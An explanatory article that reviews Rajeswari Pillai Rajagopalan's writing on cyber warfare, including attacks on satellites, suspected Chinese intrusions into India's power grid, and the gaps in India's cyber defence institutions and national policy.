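# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on cyber security and India's cyber defence institutions

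## Who is Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, and why treat cyberspace as a security domain?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who writes mainly about outer space, nuclear weapons and military competition in Asia. She approaches cyber security through those subjects, and has written about it in columns, book chapters and one long paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She usually focuses on what states do to each other through computer networks, and much less on the fraud and data theft that ordinary users face. This focus reflects the view that cyberspace has become a security domain, an area in which states compete and may fight, as they do on land, at sea, in the air and in outer space.

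From 2003 to 2007 Rajagopalan was an assistant director at India's National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the national security adviser. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Secretariat has also housed India's national cybersecurity coordinator since April 2015, but the government created that post eight years after she left, so her time there is not evidence of a background in cyber policy. She then joined the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, where she headed the nuclear and space programme and later directed the Centre for Security, Strategy & Technology. From July 2018 to July 2019 she was technical adviser to a UN group of governmental experts on preventing an arms race in outer space, and from 2018 to 2024 she wrote a weekly column on Asian strategy for The Diplomat, an online magazine. She is now a resident senior fellow at the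 Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra. ASPI credits her with writing, co-writing or editing more than a dozen books. The titles it lists concern nuclear security, space, Asian military strategy and future warfare, and none is on cyber security alone. Her work at ASPI does extend to digital issues, as Jargad (2026) thanks her for her mentorship in *Digital infrastructure in South Asia*, an ASPI report on China's role in the region.

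### The basic terms

The Indian armed forces also treat cyberspace as a domain. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, a study by IISS, a London institute for strategic research, describes an Indian joint doctrine that grouped cyber capabilities with space and special operations as a triad of strategic forces. The doctrine gave defending the country's cyberspace the same importance as defending its territory, airspace and trade routes. It also foreshadowed the Defence Cyber Agency, a joint body of the army, navy and air force that India set up in 2019. In June 2024 General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, released a separate doctrine for cyberspace operations. Aviation & Defence Universe's *CDS Gen Anil Chauhan releases Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2024) presents cyberspace as a domain of warfare alongside land, sea and air. Rajagopalan's case does not depend on these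 official positions. Her own contribution is to explain why a state would want to act in this domain at all.

Much of that account depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyber attack. But the victim must first know that an attack took place. In the UNIDIR paper *Electronic and Cyber Warfare in Outer Space*, Rajagopalan (2019) points out that the physical destruction of a satellite is hard to hide, whereas an operator whose satellite stops responding may be unable to tell sabotage from a malfunction. The operator has to settle that before asking who did it, a question she calls the "return address" problem. In her introduction to *Future Warfare and Technology*, an ORF volume she edited, Rajagopalan (2022) writes that attribution and deniability make it harder for governments to choose a response and harder to do justice during and after a war.

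Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would harm a whole country, such as power grids, hospitals and banks. It matters here because an attacker who cannot beat an army may still be able to switch off the electricity.

Cyber crime, espionage and attack are hard to tell apart because all of them can begin with the same break-in. Someone who steals a password to impersonate its owner commits a crime, and the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's information service, lists identity theft and impersonation among the offences under India's Information Technology Act of 2000. A foreign intelligence service that copies secret files and leaves the machines running is spying. An intruder who shuts the machines down, corrupts their data or makes them damage themselves is carrying out an attack.

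Jyun-yi Lee, a contributor to Rajagopalan's volume, shows how little can separate espionage from an armed attack, the legal threshold above which the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence. Lee's example is the Israeli air strike on a site in Syria in September 2007, before which the attackers may have entered the air-defence network. Lee writes that copying the enemy's sensor data may be espionage below the threshold of the use of force, but once the intruder takes over as the system's administrator, an armed attack may be imminent or already under way. A defender who sees only a single unexplained login cannot be sure which of these is happening. Rajagopalan had noted the same uncertainty in the UNIDIR paper, which says that unauthorised access is usually a crime, but that whether it can amount to international aggression "is not clear cut".

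### Why states turn to cyber means

The UNIDIR paper is about satellites, which a state can attack in several ways. Rajagopalan calls these methods counter-space capabilities, meaning military means of denying an adversary the use of space. A state can destroy a satellite by hitting it with a missile or another satellite, or damage it without contact, for instance with a laser. It can jam the radio link between satellite and ground by flooding the frequency with noise, or spoof the link by sending a false signal in place of the true one. It can also use a cyber attack to target the data and the computers that use it. Jamming stops when the jammer is switched off, but a cyber intruder who gains command of a satellite could end all its communications and ruin it permanently by burning up its propellant.

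The first reason she gives for states moving towards the electronic and cyber options is cost. A basic hacking capability is much cheaper than anti-satellite missiles. It is also much faster to develop and deploy, so a state that sees a rival pulling ahead need not wait for a long weapons programme to finish.

Rajagopalan argues that cyber operations have a fairly low barrier to entry because they cost little, many independent hackers are available, and even non-state groups can obtain the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated space during the Cold War, but now a small state or a private group can at least try to interfere with a satellite. Governments also benefit, since they can subcontract an operation to mercenary hackers and distance themselves from it.

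The argument is somewhat strained here, because Rajagopalan also says that cyber attacks on satellites require more sophistication and expertise than jamming. The two statements are consistent only if the cheap, crude capability is distinct from the ability to take over a satellite. She suggests that those who lack the skill can hire hackers, but the paper gives little evidence that hired hackers could take over a satellite. In the most advanced intrusion it describes, hackers in 2008 completed every step needed to command a US satellite, and the trail pointed to China, which already had an established space programme.

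Deniability matters most. A government can plausibly deny a cyber operation because the victim may not be sure that anything hostile happened or, if sure, may be unable to prove who was responsible. A state can therefore do harm with less risk of retaliation than if it launched a missile. It can also choose how much harm to do. Rajagopalan observes that an attacker who only wants to show an adversary what it can do need not cause much disruption. That purpose is hard to reconcile with deniability, since a warning is of little use if the recipient cannot tell who sent it. A state may want the victim to be fairly sure who was responsible but unable to prove it, though the paper does not develop this possibility.

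An attacker can reach a satellite system through the landlines that connect ground stations to ordinary networks, through users' terminals, or through the antennas on the satellites and on the ground. Commercial satellites may be more exposed than military ones. Uncertainty about why a satellite failed protects attackers, but it is also dangerous because armed forces, airlines and shipping all rely on satellites. If one fails during a crisis, a government may take the failure for the start of a war, even if the cause was natural or mechanical.

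Rajagopalan also argues that rivalries between states spread into new domains as technology opens them up. Her example is India and China, whose military competition she sees reflected in a space race between them. She adds in a footnote that India pays more attention to this race than China does, because China measures itself against the United States. The paper has no similar passage on their rivalry in cyberspace, but it does connect space and cyberspace in general terms. She argues that competition between the major space powers has led to more frequent use of electronic and cyber capabilities, and that this competition and widely available cyber tools are weakening older habits of restraint, such as leaving other countries' satellites alone.

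### Cyber among other military technologies

Rajagopalan wrote the closing chapter of the 2022 volume with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan, and its views belong to all three. The chapter discusses cyber alongside space, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. It follows RAND, an American research organisation, in defining cyber warfare as actions by a state or an international organisation to attack and try to damage another nation's computers or networks. This is narrower than the account in the UNIDIR paper. RAND's definition excludes a hacker group acting on its own but includes one working secretly for a government, so even deciding whether an incident counts as warfare requires attribution.

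Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan see the main change as the ability of cyber attacks to disrupt physical equipment. As more of this equipment goes online, an attack that once could only steal or corrupt information can stop a train or cut power to a hospital, and a failure in one system can bring down others that depend on it. They cite a finding by the technology company NTT that attackers targeted nearly half of all organisations worldwide in 2021, and another that attacks on critical infrastructure and supply chains had doubled in two years. These figures show how common hostile activity is, but they are weak evidence about war because they include attackers of every kind, including criminals. Their examples of state action are more relevant: the Stuxnet attack on Iranian nuclear facilities, which they say the United States allegedly initiated, operations by China and North Korea against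 foreign targets, and Russian attacks on Ukraine.

The chapter's most interesting argument is about how cyber, space and nuclear risks combine. Nuclear weapons and their control systems contain digital parts through which an adversary might gain access. Early-warning satellites, which alert a government to incoming missiles, are vulnerable to the cheap and deniable methods described in the UNIDIR paper. A government that fears a rival could blind those satellites without warning may decide to launch its own missiles at the first sign of an attack, before it can be sure the sign is genuine, or to build a larger arsenal so that enough of it survives. A cyber capability could therefore make nuclear war somewhat more likely even if nobody has used it. According to the chapter, a draft final document for the 2020 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the importance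 of cybersecurity but contained no concrete steps for dealing with such risks.

This is a chain of possibilities, and the authors describe no case in which a cyber attack disabled an early-warning satellite. They also concede that states would not normally consider the most extreme responses, such as striking first at an adversary's leadership. Still, the argument is a better reason to treat cyberspace as a security domain than a count of incidents would be, because it shows how trouble there could spread to states' most dangerous weapons.

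The chapter's section on artificial intelligence is mostly about autonomous weapons and the laws of war, and relates only slightly to cyber security. The chapter lists cyber security among several military uses of AI, along with intelligence gathering and logistics, and names both AI and offensive cyber capabilities as technologies that add to nuclear risk.

### How much had actually happened

Most of this concerns what states could do and why they might want to. By 2019, according to Rajagopalan, many states had cyber capabilities against space systems, but few incidents had been openly acknowledged and verified. She lists four reported cyber cases: intrusions into two US satellites in 2007 and 2008, a 2014 hack of the US weather and ocean agency, Russian-speaking hackers' use of Turla malware against satellites with unencrypted links, and a 2018 theft of NASA staff records. She reports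 no physical damage to a satellite in any of them, and the NASA thieves do not seem to have compromised any missions. Her list for electronic warfare has eleven entries, but it mixes capabilities with actual uses, and she labels it unverified. Official concern went well beyond this record. In 2017, she notes, a senior US military officer called cyber attacks the "No. 1 counter-space threat".

A list of cyber attacks could be short because attacks are easy to deny and hard to tell from faults, or because they are rare. Nothing in the public record of 2019 could distinguish between these explanations, so the argument from deniability rested almost entirely on reasoning about incentives rather than on cases.

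One hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyber attack struck KA-SAT, a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, and cut off public authorities, businesses and other users in Ukraine. The European Union blamed Russia in a declaration that Norway joined on 11 May (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina*, 2022). In *Space and cyberspace*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Raju and Saalman describe persistent cyber attacks on space systems and other critical infrastructure during the war, including one on a commercial satellite company's ground terminals, which Rajagopalan had listed as a weak point.

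The number of cyber operations has also grown. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) count 161 operations by Russian and Ukrainian sources against 72 space-sector entities on both sides between February 2022 and March 2025, or more than four a month. The editors' summary of the full study, *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Samson and Brett, 2026), adds that only non-destructive counter-space capabilities are being used in active conflicts, although many countries continue to develop destructive ones.

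These findings support Rajagopalan's points about the drift away from missiles and about access, though access does not guarantee competence. When the Finnish company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images, for example, a pro-Russian hacker group called for an attack on the company but published a web address that belonged to the European Space Agency. The findings give less support to her point about deniability, since the European Union publicly accused Russia after only eleven weeks. But Russia was by then openly at war with Ukraine, and European governments had little to lose by naming it. All four cyber cases in the 2019 paper arose outside open war between the states concerned, where governments have more to lose by making an accusation and a denial is easier to sustain.

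## What cyber threat does China pose to India?

Most of the evidence against China shows only that hackers gained access to Indian networks. Since 2020, hackers linked to China appear to have entered the networks of organisations that run India's power grid. An intruder would find little worth stealing there but could do great harm. In her most direct statement on the subject, Rajagopalan has written that the hackers cut off electricity, but nobody has shown that they did.

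### What Rajagopalan has written about China

That statement comes from *US Official Warns of China's Growing Offensive Cyber Power*, a 12 February 2024 column in The Diplomat. The column mostly reports on a US House of Representatives hearing, where Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves in American infrastructure and planned to attack civilians as well as the military. Wray also described an operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had taken over hundreds of routers and used them to hide its reconnaissance of energy, water, transport and communications networks.

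Rajagopalan discusses India only at the end. She writes that it is equally vulnerable and that Chinese state-backed actors have attacked its critical infrastructure, including an attack on the electricity grid that she says caused the Mumbai power cut of October 2020. She wants India to learn from the American testimony, build resilience and spare capacity, and work more closely with the United States and other countries that face similar attacks.

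She writes much less about China in her other articles. In *The AIIMS cyberattack reflects India’s critical vulnerabilities*, which ORF published in December 2022, she does not blame China for the attack on the AIIMS hospital in Delhi. Warning about threats to Indian drug makers, she cites a security company's count of 15 hacking campaigns, of which seven were from Russia, four from China, three from North Korea and one from Iran. When Michigan Public (2022) quoted her that month on India's weaknesses, she pointed to users' poor awareness of the risks and to old technology. Her late 2023 column, *India’s Cyber Vulnerabilities Grow*, does not mention China. Her April 2024 Diplomat column, *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Outer Space*, doesn't either, although it relays an American warning about unnamed foreign intelligence agencies that target the space industry.

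She also seems not to have written about the power-grid case when it was news. Her author page at The Diplomat lists columns from the spring of 2021 on Chinese troops, a Chinese-backed port in Sri Lanka and China's Mars rover, but no headline about a cyber attack. She seems to have written nothing on Chinese hacking of India for The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, either. The detailed evidence therefore has to come from other people.

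### The satellite cases

The 2019 UNIDIR paper contains evidence against China, though the victims were American. Its account of the 2007 and 2008 satellite intrusions originates in a 2011 report by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The hackers, who were traced to China, got in over the internet through a ground station in Norway. In 2008 they could have stolen data, damaged the solar panels by turning them, or moved the satellite.

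According to Rajagopalan, the US government said that the nature of the attack pointed to Chinese hackers and that the attack was consistent with policy documents from China's military, but it did not directly accuse anyone. The consistency with those documents is weak evidence, since anyone can read a published document and many armed forces would like to be able to disable satellites.

The 2014 case is less firmly linked to China. The US weather and ocean agency confirmed that someone had hacked one of its satellites without compromising any data, but only news reports blamed China. Rajagopalan distinguishes between these levels of certainty. China's denial appears only in a footnote to the 2014 case, as the headline of a Reuters report. That report dates from October 2011, so the denial must concern the 2007 and 2008 intrusions.

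### RedEcho and the power grid

The main Indian case comes from Recorded Future, an American company that tracks cyber threats. Its *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021) describes suspected intrusions into ten power-sector organisations and two seaports from mid-2020. The ten included four of India's five regional load despatch centres, the control rooms that keep electricity supply and demand in balance. They also included two state control centres, a high-voltage substation and a coal-fired power station.

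Working from outside these networks, Recorded Future scanned the internet for servers that controlled ShadowPad, a backdoor program that gives an intruder lasting remote access. It found 21 internet addresses belonging to the ten power organisations communicating with those servers. The traffic went on for several months, and there was little sign that the servers were used against anyone outside India. Some of the servers used web addresses that imitated those of Indian companies, including one nearly identical to the address of NTPC, a large electricity generator.

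This is good evidence that someone had singled out the Indian grid. It cannot show what the intruders did there, because Recorded Future had no access to the grid's systems and could not examine the malware, as Creators' *Mumbai's Electrical Blackout* points out.

The attribution to China rests on RedEcho's tools, servers and targets. At least five Chinese groups used ShadowPad. Some had ties to the army and others to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. RedEcho's servers and targets overlapped with those of two of these groups, APT41 and Tonto Team. The company did not consider the overlap enough to attribute the activity to either group, so it gave the activity a separate name. It identified no individual or government office behind the campaign.

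The hackers' aim can only be inferred. Recorded Future reasoned that a control centre offers little to a commercial spy, so the hackers were more likely pre-positioning, which means gaining access now to use later. China might use such access to display its power, to influence Indian opinion during a diplomatic confrontation, or to prepare for sabotage. The Sunday Guardian (2021) went further, arguing that because the campaign coincided with the fighting in the Galwan Valley, where Indian and Chinese soldiers died in June 2020, the hackers appeared to be warning India not to contest China's claims there.

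The dates do not fit this reading well. Recorded Future's own records show that someone registered the imitation NTPC address in July 2019 and that one of the servers was active by that September, well before the border clashes began in May 2020. The crisis may still have intensified a campaign already in preparation. IISS also describes a sharp rise in Chinese activity against Indian networks after June 2020. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #230*, Indian police counted 40,300 attempted attacks in five days that month and traced most of them to the Chinese city of Chengdu. The location does not prove government involvement, and Beijing denies responsibility.

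According to the Delhi Policy Group's *Crafting India's Response to State-sponsored Cyberattacks* (2021), Recorded Future's chief executive, Christopher Ahlberg, said that the hackers began to wind down their activity after 28 February 2021, the day the company's findings became public. But in April 2022 Recorded Future reported that suspected Chinese hackers had targeted at least seven state grid control centres in northern India, near the disputed border in Ladakh. An expert interviewed in The Week's *After Ladakh cyber attack India needs to prepare for future threats* (2022) said that such groups were easy to trace to a Chinese network but that little else was known about them.

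Ahlberg, the company's chief, told The Week (2022) that China turned towards India after agreeing with the United States in 2015 that neither government would support the theft of intellectual property. This may partly explain the attention to India, but Volt Typhoon shows that Chinese hackers kept targeting the United States. Ahlberg also hoped to work with the Indian government, so the company had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

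### Did hackers cause the Mumbai power cut?

On 12 October 2020, the power failed in Mumbai and trains stopped. Local media later linked the failure to malware at a state control centre in Padgha, outside the city. Recorded Future wrote that this link "remains unsubstantiated". Its list of suspected victims includes the control centre for western India and Mumbai's port, but not Padgha.

The idea that China had caused the blackout spread mainly through the press. Kakar (2021), in *Increasing cyber threat*, describes a New York Times article that blamed RedEcho and suggested the blackout might have been a warning from Beijing. Indian ministers then contradicted each other. According to ThePrint's *Don’t rush to give clean chit to China*, Anil Deshmukh, home minister of Mumbai's state, Maharashtra, spoke of possible "cyber-sabotage" based on a preliminary report. R. K. Singh, the national power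 minister, blamed "human error". Each may have had a reason to prefer his own explanation, since sabotage would excuse the state's electricity system and human error would spare the national government calls for retaliation.

Both ministers could have been partly right, because malware can be present in a network without causing a fault there. The power ministry maintained that the national grid operator's functions were unaffected. But according to the Deccan Herald's *Did China just wake us up to cyberwar*, the ministry also referred to an alert from CERT-In, so the government had some warning of its own. The Sunday Guardian concluded that outsiders could not know the cause without an analysis of the malware or confirmation from Indian officials.

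Rajagopalan's unqualified claim in 2024 that Chinese state-backed actors caused the outage therefore goes beyond the evidence. Oddly, she was more careful about the American satellites, even though the US government had at least suggested that China was involved. Her practical advice still holds, because a city that loses its trains for hours needs better backup whether a hacker or a careless engineer caused the failure.

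### Who runs China's cyber operations?

In 2015 China began combining its military cyber and space units in a new organisation, the Strategic Support Force. Katoch (2024), a retired Indian general, lists its functions as intelligence, psychological operations, technical reconnaissance, and electronic, cyber and space warfare. Shankar, another retired general, says the Force divided this work between two departments. The Space Systems Department launched and tracked satellites and prepared for war in space. The Network Systems Department handled cyber espionage, cyber attack, and electronic and psychological warfare. Combining espionage with attack is practical because both can begin with the same break-in.

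China dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024 and replaced it with a Cyberspace Force, an Aerospace Force and a new Information Support Force, which runs the military's own networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Cyber and space units therefore no longer share a headquarters below the Commission, although nothing suggests that China has given up using them together.

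The reorganisation is only a limited guide to the threat to India, because the Ministry of State Security has taken over most of the espionage that the army used to run, according to Open's *Beware of Cyber China*. The ministry often works through private companies. In 2020 US prosecutors charged five APT41 hackers whom they connected to one such company in Chengdu. RedEcho overlapped with both APT41, which has links to the ministry, and Tonto Team, which has links to the army, so its campaign could have come from either the ministry or the army. Rajagopalan's 2024 column does not discuss how China divides this work, and says only that China has built up consequential capabilities without a formal strategy for cyber offence.

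### Pakistan, North Korea and criminals

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Pakistan as historically the more immediate threat to India, in cyberspace as elsewhere, and says India's strategic focus has since shifted towards China. The shift is awkward because India depends on Chinese imports and may still need Chinese investment and expertise.

India's attention returned to Pakistan in the spring of 2025, when a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir led to Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan. Foreign Policy India (2026) reports that Maharashtra's cyber police counted more than 1.5 million attacks on Indian systems after Pahalgam. According to Taiwan Insight's *From Missiles to Malware* (2025), these included malware, false GPS signals and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. The police judged that only about 150 had succeeded. In some more serious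 cases, attackers used imitation Indian web addresses, including one named after the National Defence College, to install a program that could record keystrokes, steal passwords and capture screens.

North Korea is the most likely culprit in another well-known case. In October 2019 India's state nuclear power company confirmed that malware had infected a computer at the Kudankulam nuclear plant, a day after a plant official had denied an attack. The computer was on the administrative network, which the company said had no connection to the reactor controls. Analysts identified the malware as Dtrack and linked it to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Guessing the attacker from the target is risky, since anyone reasoning from India's rivalries alone would probably have suspected Pakistan or China. Rajagopalan has written at length about nuclear security, but none of her four cyber articles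 from 2022 to 2024 mentions the case.

Criminals probably account for much of the everyday damage. In the 2022 ORF article, Rajagopalan cites 248 data breaches at Indian banks between June 2018 and March 2022, and a 51 per cent rise in ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay. ISAS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, cites a 2023 report that ranked India the world's most targeted country, with 13.7 per cent of attacks. Figures like these measure how often attacks happen and are little help in deciding which attacker matters most.

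India may also be carrying out cyber attacks on China. In 2020, Recorded Future observed Sidewinder, a group it suspects of working for the Indian state, targeting Chinese military and government bodies. ThePrint adds that researchers have found the group's attacks in Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh. Rajagopalan's columns don't cover these suspected Indian operations.

The emphasis on China is still reasonable if the concern is war. Pakistan's supporters and ordinary criminals cause more visible trouble, but on the public evidence only Chinese groups have sought access to so much of the grid at once. General Bipin Rawat, then India's chief of defence staff, admitted that China could disrupt Indian systems (Chanakya Forum, 2024). For most hospitals, banks and companies, however, China is unlikely to be the most pressing danger.

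### The threat in 2025 and 2026

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) account of a closed meeting of officials and experts in India warns that China's growing offensive capabilities leave defenders of critical infrastructure less time to respond. Artificial intelligence has since added to the pressure. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that their methods were not new but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. India's count of 1.5 million attacks dates from before this rise, so it cannot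 show whether India has had a similar one.

The British findings largely support Rajagopalan's 2019 claim that the barrier to entry is fairly low, at least for the basic, crude capability she had in mind. The Indian figures from 2025 suggest qualifying that claim, because there were many attempts but few successes. RedEcho's rented servers and imitation web addresses were within the reach of almost anyone, but its months-long campaign against a national grid, with a backdoor that Chinese groups shared among themselves, took organisation and patience.

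The low cost of hacking also makes it harder to single out China, which could always afford to hack and gains less from cheaper tools than a small group does. If more people can attack India's infrastructure, any given intrusion will have more suspects, and Beijing's denials will be harder to disprove.

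## Has India built the institutions and policy it needs?

India has set up most of the cyber defence bodies a country would want. It has been slower to give them staff, money and clear authority, and the national policy they work under dates from 2013. Rajagopalan has written more about the resulting damage than about the bodies, so much of the detail on how they work comes from other people.

### An agency instead of a command

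In 2012 the chiefs of the army, navy and air force asked for three joint commands, for cyberspace, space and special operations. A government task force under Naresh Chandra, a former cabinet secretary, recommended the same that year. According to Katoch, the defence ministry replied that these should be divisions instead. In 2018 the cabinet's security committee approved agencies, which were smaller still. SpaceWatch.Global reports that the chiefs had wanted three-star generals in charge, but the cabinet preferred agencies under two-star officers, built from existing resources. The Defence Cyber Agency grew out of an older military body, the Defence Information Assurance and Research Agency. Rear Admiral Mohit Gupta became its first head in 2019. The agency comes under the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, a post that the chief of defence staff now holds.

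Sources disagree about when the Defence Cyber Agency began work. Defence.Capital's *India ready with agencies to counter rivals* (2019) presented all three agencies as ready that December, while ISAS (2022) says the Defence Cyber Agency was founded in 2021. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) says the ministry established it in 2019 and that it has been operational since 2021. Wikipedia's article *Defence Cyber Agency* says it was established in September 2018, was activated in November 2019 and began operations in August 2021. A 2021 start is more credible, because in February 2021 a parliamentary committee reported that the defence ministry lacked the money to make the three agencies operational.

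Sameer Patil, an ORF researcher, cites that committee in a chapter for *Momentous Changes*, a volume on military reform edited by Mukherjee, Rajagopalan and Rajeev (2023). The shortfall was 3.99 billion rupees, about 55 million US dollars at the time. Patil also reports that the Defence Cyber Agency had 150 of its roughly 1,000 planned staff.

A command would differ from an agency in its head's rank and in its control over forces. Three-star officers lead the Indian army's regional commands, so the two-star head of the Defence Cyber Agency must coordinate with officers who outrank him. A commander normally has his own forces to order into action. The Defence Cyber Agency controls joint cyber operations, but the army, navy and air force have each kept their own cyber group and emergency response team. Patil quotes a group of retired officers who described an agency as "perhaps lowest in the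 rung" and doubted that it could deter anyone.

According to Patil, the government thought India should not create such commands until it had the capabilities to fill them. This is reasonable up to a point, since giving an agency's head a third star would not produce the 850 missing specialists. But it is also somewhat circular, because an agency without money or staff will struggle to build the capabilities that would justify making it a command. K. J. Singh, a retired general quoted by SpaceWatch.Global, wanted the agencies to become commands eventually and to hire civilian experts on contract in the meantime.

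Officials have published little about what the Defence Cyber Agency does. Patil writes that most analysts think it both defends military networks and attacks foreign ones. Its reported methods include hacking, surveillance and honeytraps, in which an agent uses a false friendship or romance to extract secrets. Some Indian officers oppose the offensive work, arguing that it takes a lot of time and money and raises legal and ethical problems for a democracy. Bharadwaj adds that the National Technical Research Organisation, India's signals intelligence agency, also carries out cyber operations, and that nobody has clearly divided the work between the two agencies.

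### What Rajagopalan says about the agencies

In their introduction to *Momentous Changes*, Mukherjee, Rajagopalan and their co-editor say that the government created the new cyber and space agencies as independent joint bodies to coordinate operations. They welcome this as part of a serious effort at military reform, and expect new technology to help the armed forces rely less on large numbers of soldiers. But they caution that "translating capacity into capability is now the pertinent issue." They also call the neglect of a proposed national defence university inexplicable, which matters because the military is short of specialists.

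The specific complaints about money, staff and rank come from Patil. The editors summarise his chapter, including its finding that funding and operational limits are holding the military back, but they don't say whether India should replace the Defence Cyber Agency with a command.

Rajagopalan's essays on space explain why India wanted a parallel body for that field. In *India's Space Priorities Are Shifting Toward National Security*, Rajagopalan (2022) expects the rivalry with China to be a major influence on Indian space policy. In *India's Strategy In Space Is Changing*, she notes that France and other countries were creating space forces too.

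The Defence Space Agency has had similar trouble growing into a command. A defence source told Business Standard that the air force had proposed a space command and wanted to own the domain, but the army and navy objected because their operations also depended on satellites. Money was another obstacle. The Wire's *As Space Security Scares Mount, India Works on Military Space Capabilities* reports that a joint aerospace command may take a decade or more to become fully operational. Every service also depends on computer networks, so a cyber command could easily provoke the same dispute.

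### The breaches of 2022 and 2023

Rajagopalan's most detailed writing on India's weaknesses is about civilian systems, which are mostly outside the Defence Cyber Agency's remit. Her November 2023 column, *India's Cyber Vulnerabilities Grow*, appeared after India had used its G20 presidency to promote its digital public infrastructure (state-backed systems such as the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment network). She argues that India has built these systems faster than it has learned to protect their data.

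In her main example, the American security company Resecurity reported in October 2023 that someone using the name pwn0001 was offering 815 million Indian identity and passport records for sale on a criminal forum. The seller wanted $80,000 for the whole collection and claimed to have taken it from the Indian Council of Medical Research. As proof, the seller posted four samples, one with 100,000 records. Rajagopalan says this appears to be one of the worst breaches India has suffered, but notes that the data may have come from a third party that collects identity documents to check its customers. Indian media said the Central Bureau of Investigation was looking into the case.

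The samples suggest that the seller had some genuine data, though 100,000 records are only about one in 8,000 of those on offer. The asking price, about one cent per hundred records, is no evidence that the rest were complete or recent.

The attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a large public hospital in Delhi, is better documented. In November 2022 ransomware disabled its laboratory, billing, reporting and appointment systems. Michigan Public's *Cyberattacks on hospitals thwart India's push to digitize health care*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes staff handing out paper bills and patients sleeping under an overpass because they feared the trip home would cost too much. Two weeks later the servers were only starting to recover. Rajagopalan writes in her column that the Delhi police denied reports of a ransom demand. This was out of date by 2023,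 because NPR had reported that the police later confirmed the attackers were holding data for ransom.

In her December 2022 comments to NPR, Rajagopalan also said that India should study how hackers' methods change, and that it would "pay a serious price if it is seen as an easy target". Srinivas Kodali, a technology researcher, wanted the government to take responsibility for protecting patient data. Its plan to give every Indian a digital health record requires each hospital to protect the data it collects, which Kodali thought unrealistic. The neighbouring Safdarjung Hospital lost its servers for a day at about the same time but avoided a data breach, mostly by luck.

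The column's third large case is disputed. In June 2023, according to reports, an automated account on the messaging service Telegram was revealing the personal details of people who had registered for vaccination on CoWIN, a government website. The government strongly denied a breach. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said the account seemed to be using old data stolen from other databases. If he was right, CoWIN was not at fault, but the data had still been stolen from somewhere else, so the case hardly weakens Rajagopalan's argument.

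She supports these cases with evidence from companies and a professional body. Microsoft put India among the three most attacked countries in the Asia-Pacific region, with 13 per cent of the attacks there. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, ranked India second in the world for data breaches in 2022. The security company CloudSEK described a money-laundering scheme that exploited UPI. Companies like these profit from alarm, and a country with hundreds of millions of internet users will rank high on any simple count. ISACA, an association for IT professionals, found that 40 per cent of Indian cyber security teams were understaffed, which is the most useful figure because it points to something India could fix.

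Rajagopalan's column makes a good case that India has a cyber security problem but offers little help in deciding which institution should solve it. She recommends that India adopt a "cybersecurity-first attitude" but does not say who should instil it, pay for it or answer for a failure. She cites CERT-In only for a figure on the rise in ransomware, and does not mention the Defence Cyber Agency, the National Security Council Secretariat or the national strategy, which was by then several years late.

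### Who is in charge?

Another attack like the one on AIIMS would involve several bodies. CERT-In, which belongs to the IT ministry, collects reports of incidents, issues warnings and coordinates the response. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report an incident within six hours of detecting it. It has no power to investigate or prosecute anyone. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency, is responsible for protecting essential computer systems, including those in health care. State police forces would investigate the crime, with help from the home ministry's Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre.

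Until 2024 the government's rules for dividing work between ministries gave no ministry sole charge of cyber security. Bharadwaj describes the turf wars that followed, including reports that the home ministry tried to take over CERT-In. In September 2024 the government amended the rules to give cyber security to the IT ministry, cyber crime to the home ministry and telecom networks to the telecommunications department. It also made the National Security Council Secretariat responsible for "overall coordination and strategic direction". This gave the national cybersecurity coordinator, who works in the secretariat, a much clearer mandate.

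This is probably the most important institutional change since Rajagopalan's column, but coordinating ministries does not mean having authority over them. A parliamentary committee asked for a single central authority in 2023, and India still doesn't have one. Bharadwaj is wary of creating one because separate bodies can act quickly without waiting for orders. He is more worried about overlaps between their roles. For instance, if hackers attacked an essential telecom network, it is unclear how the infrastructure centre, CERT-In, the telecommunications department and the home ministry would work together.

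The amended rules also do not mention the armed forces. This omission matters when a civilian system might become a military target, as with the suspected Chinese intrusions into the power grid. The Defence Cyber Agency protects the military's own networks, and the rules do not specify when, if ever, it should help defend a power company.

### The policy of 2013 and its missing successor

The IT ministry issued the National Cyber Security Policy in 2013, before the national coordinator, the Defence Cyber Agency or UPI existed. In July 2019 the government set up a task force, with members from fourteen agencies and ministries, to update it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a new policy in his Independence Day speech in August 2020. The government later told Parliament that it had drafted a National Cyber Security Strategy 2021 but gave no deadline, according to The Hindu's *The status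 of India’s National Cyber Security Strategy*.

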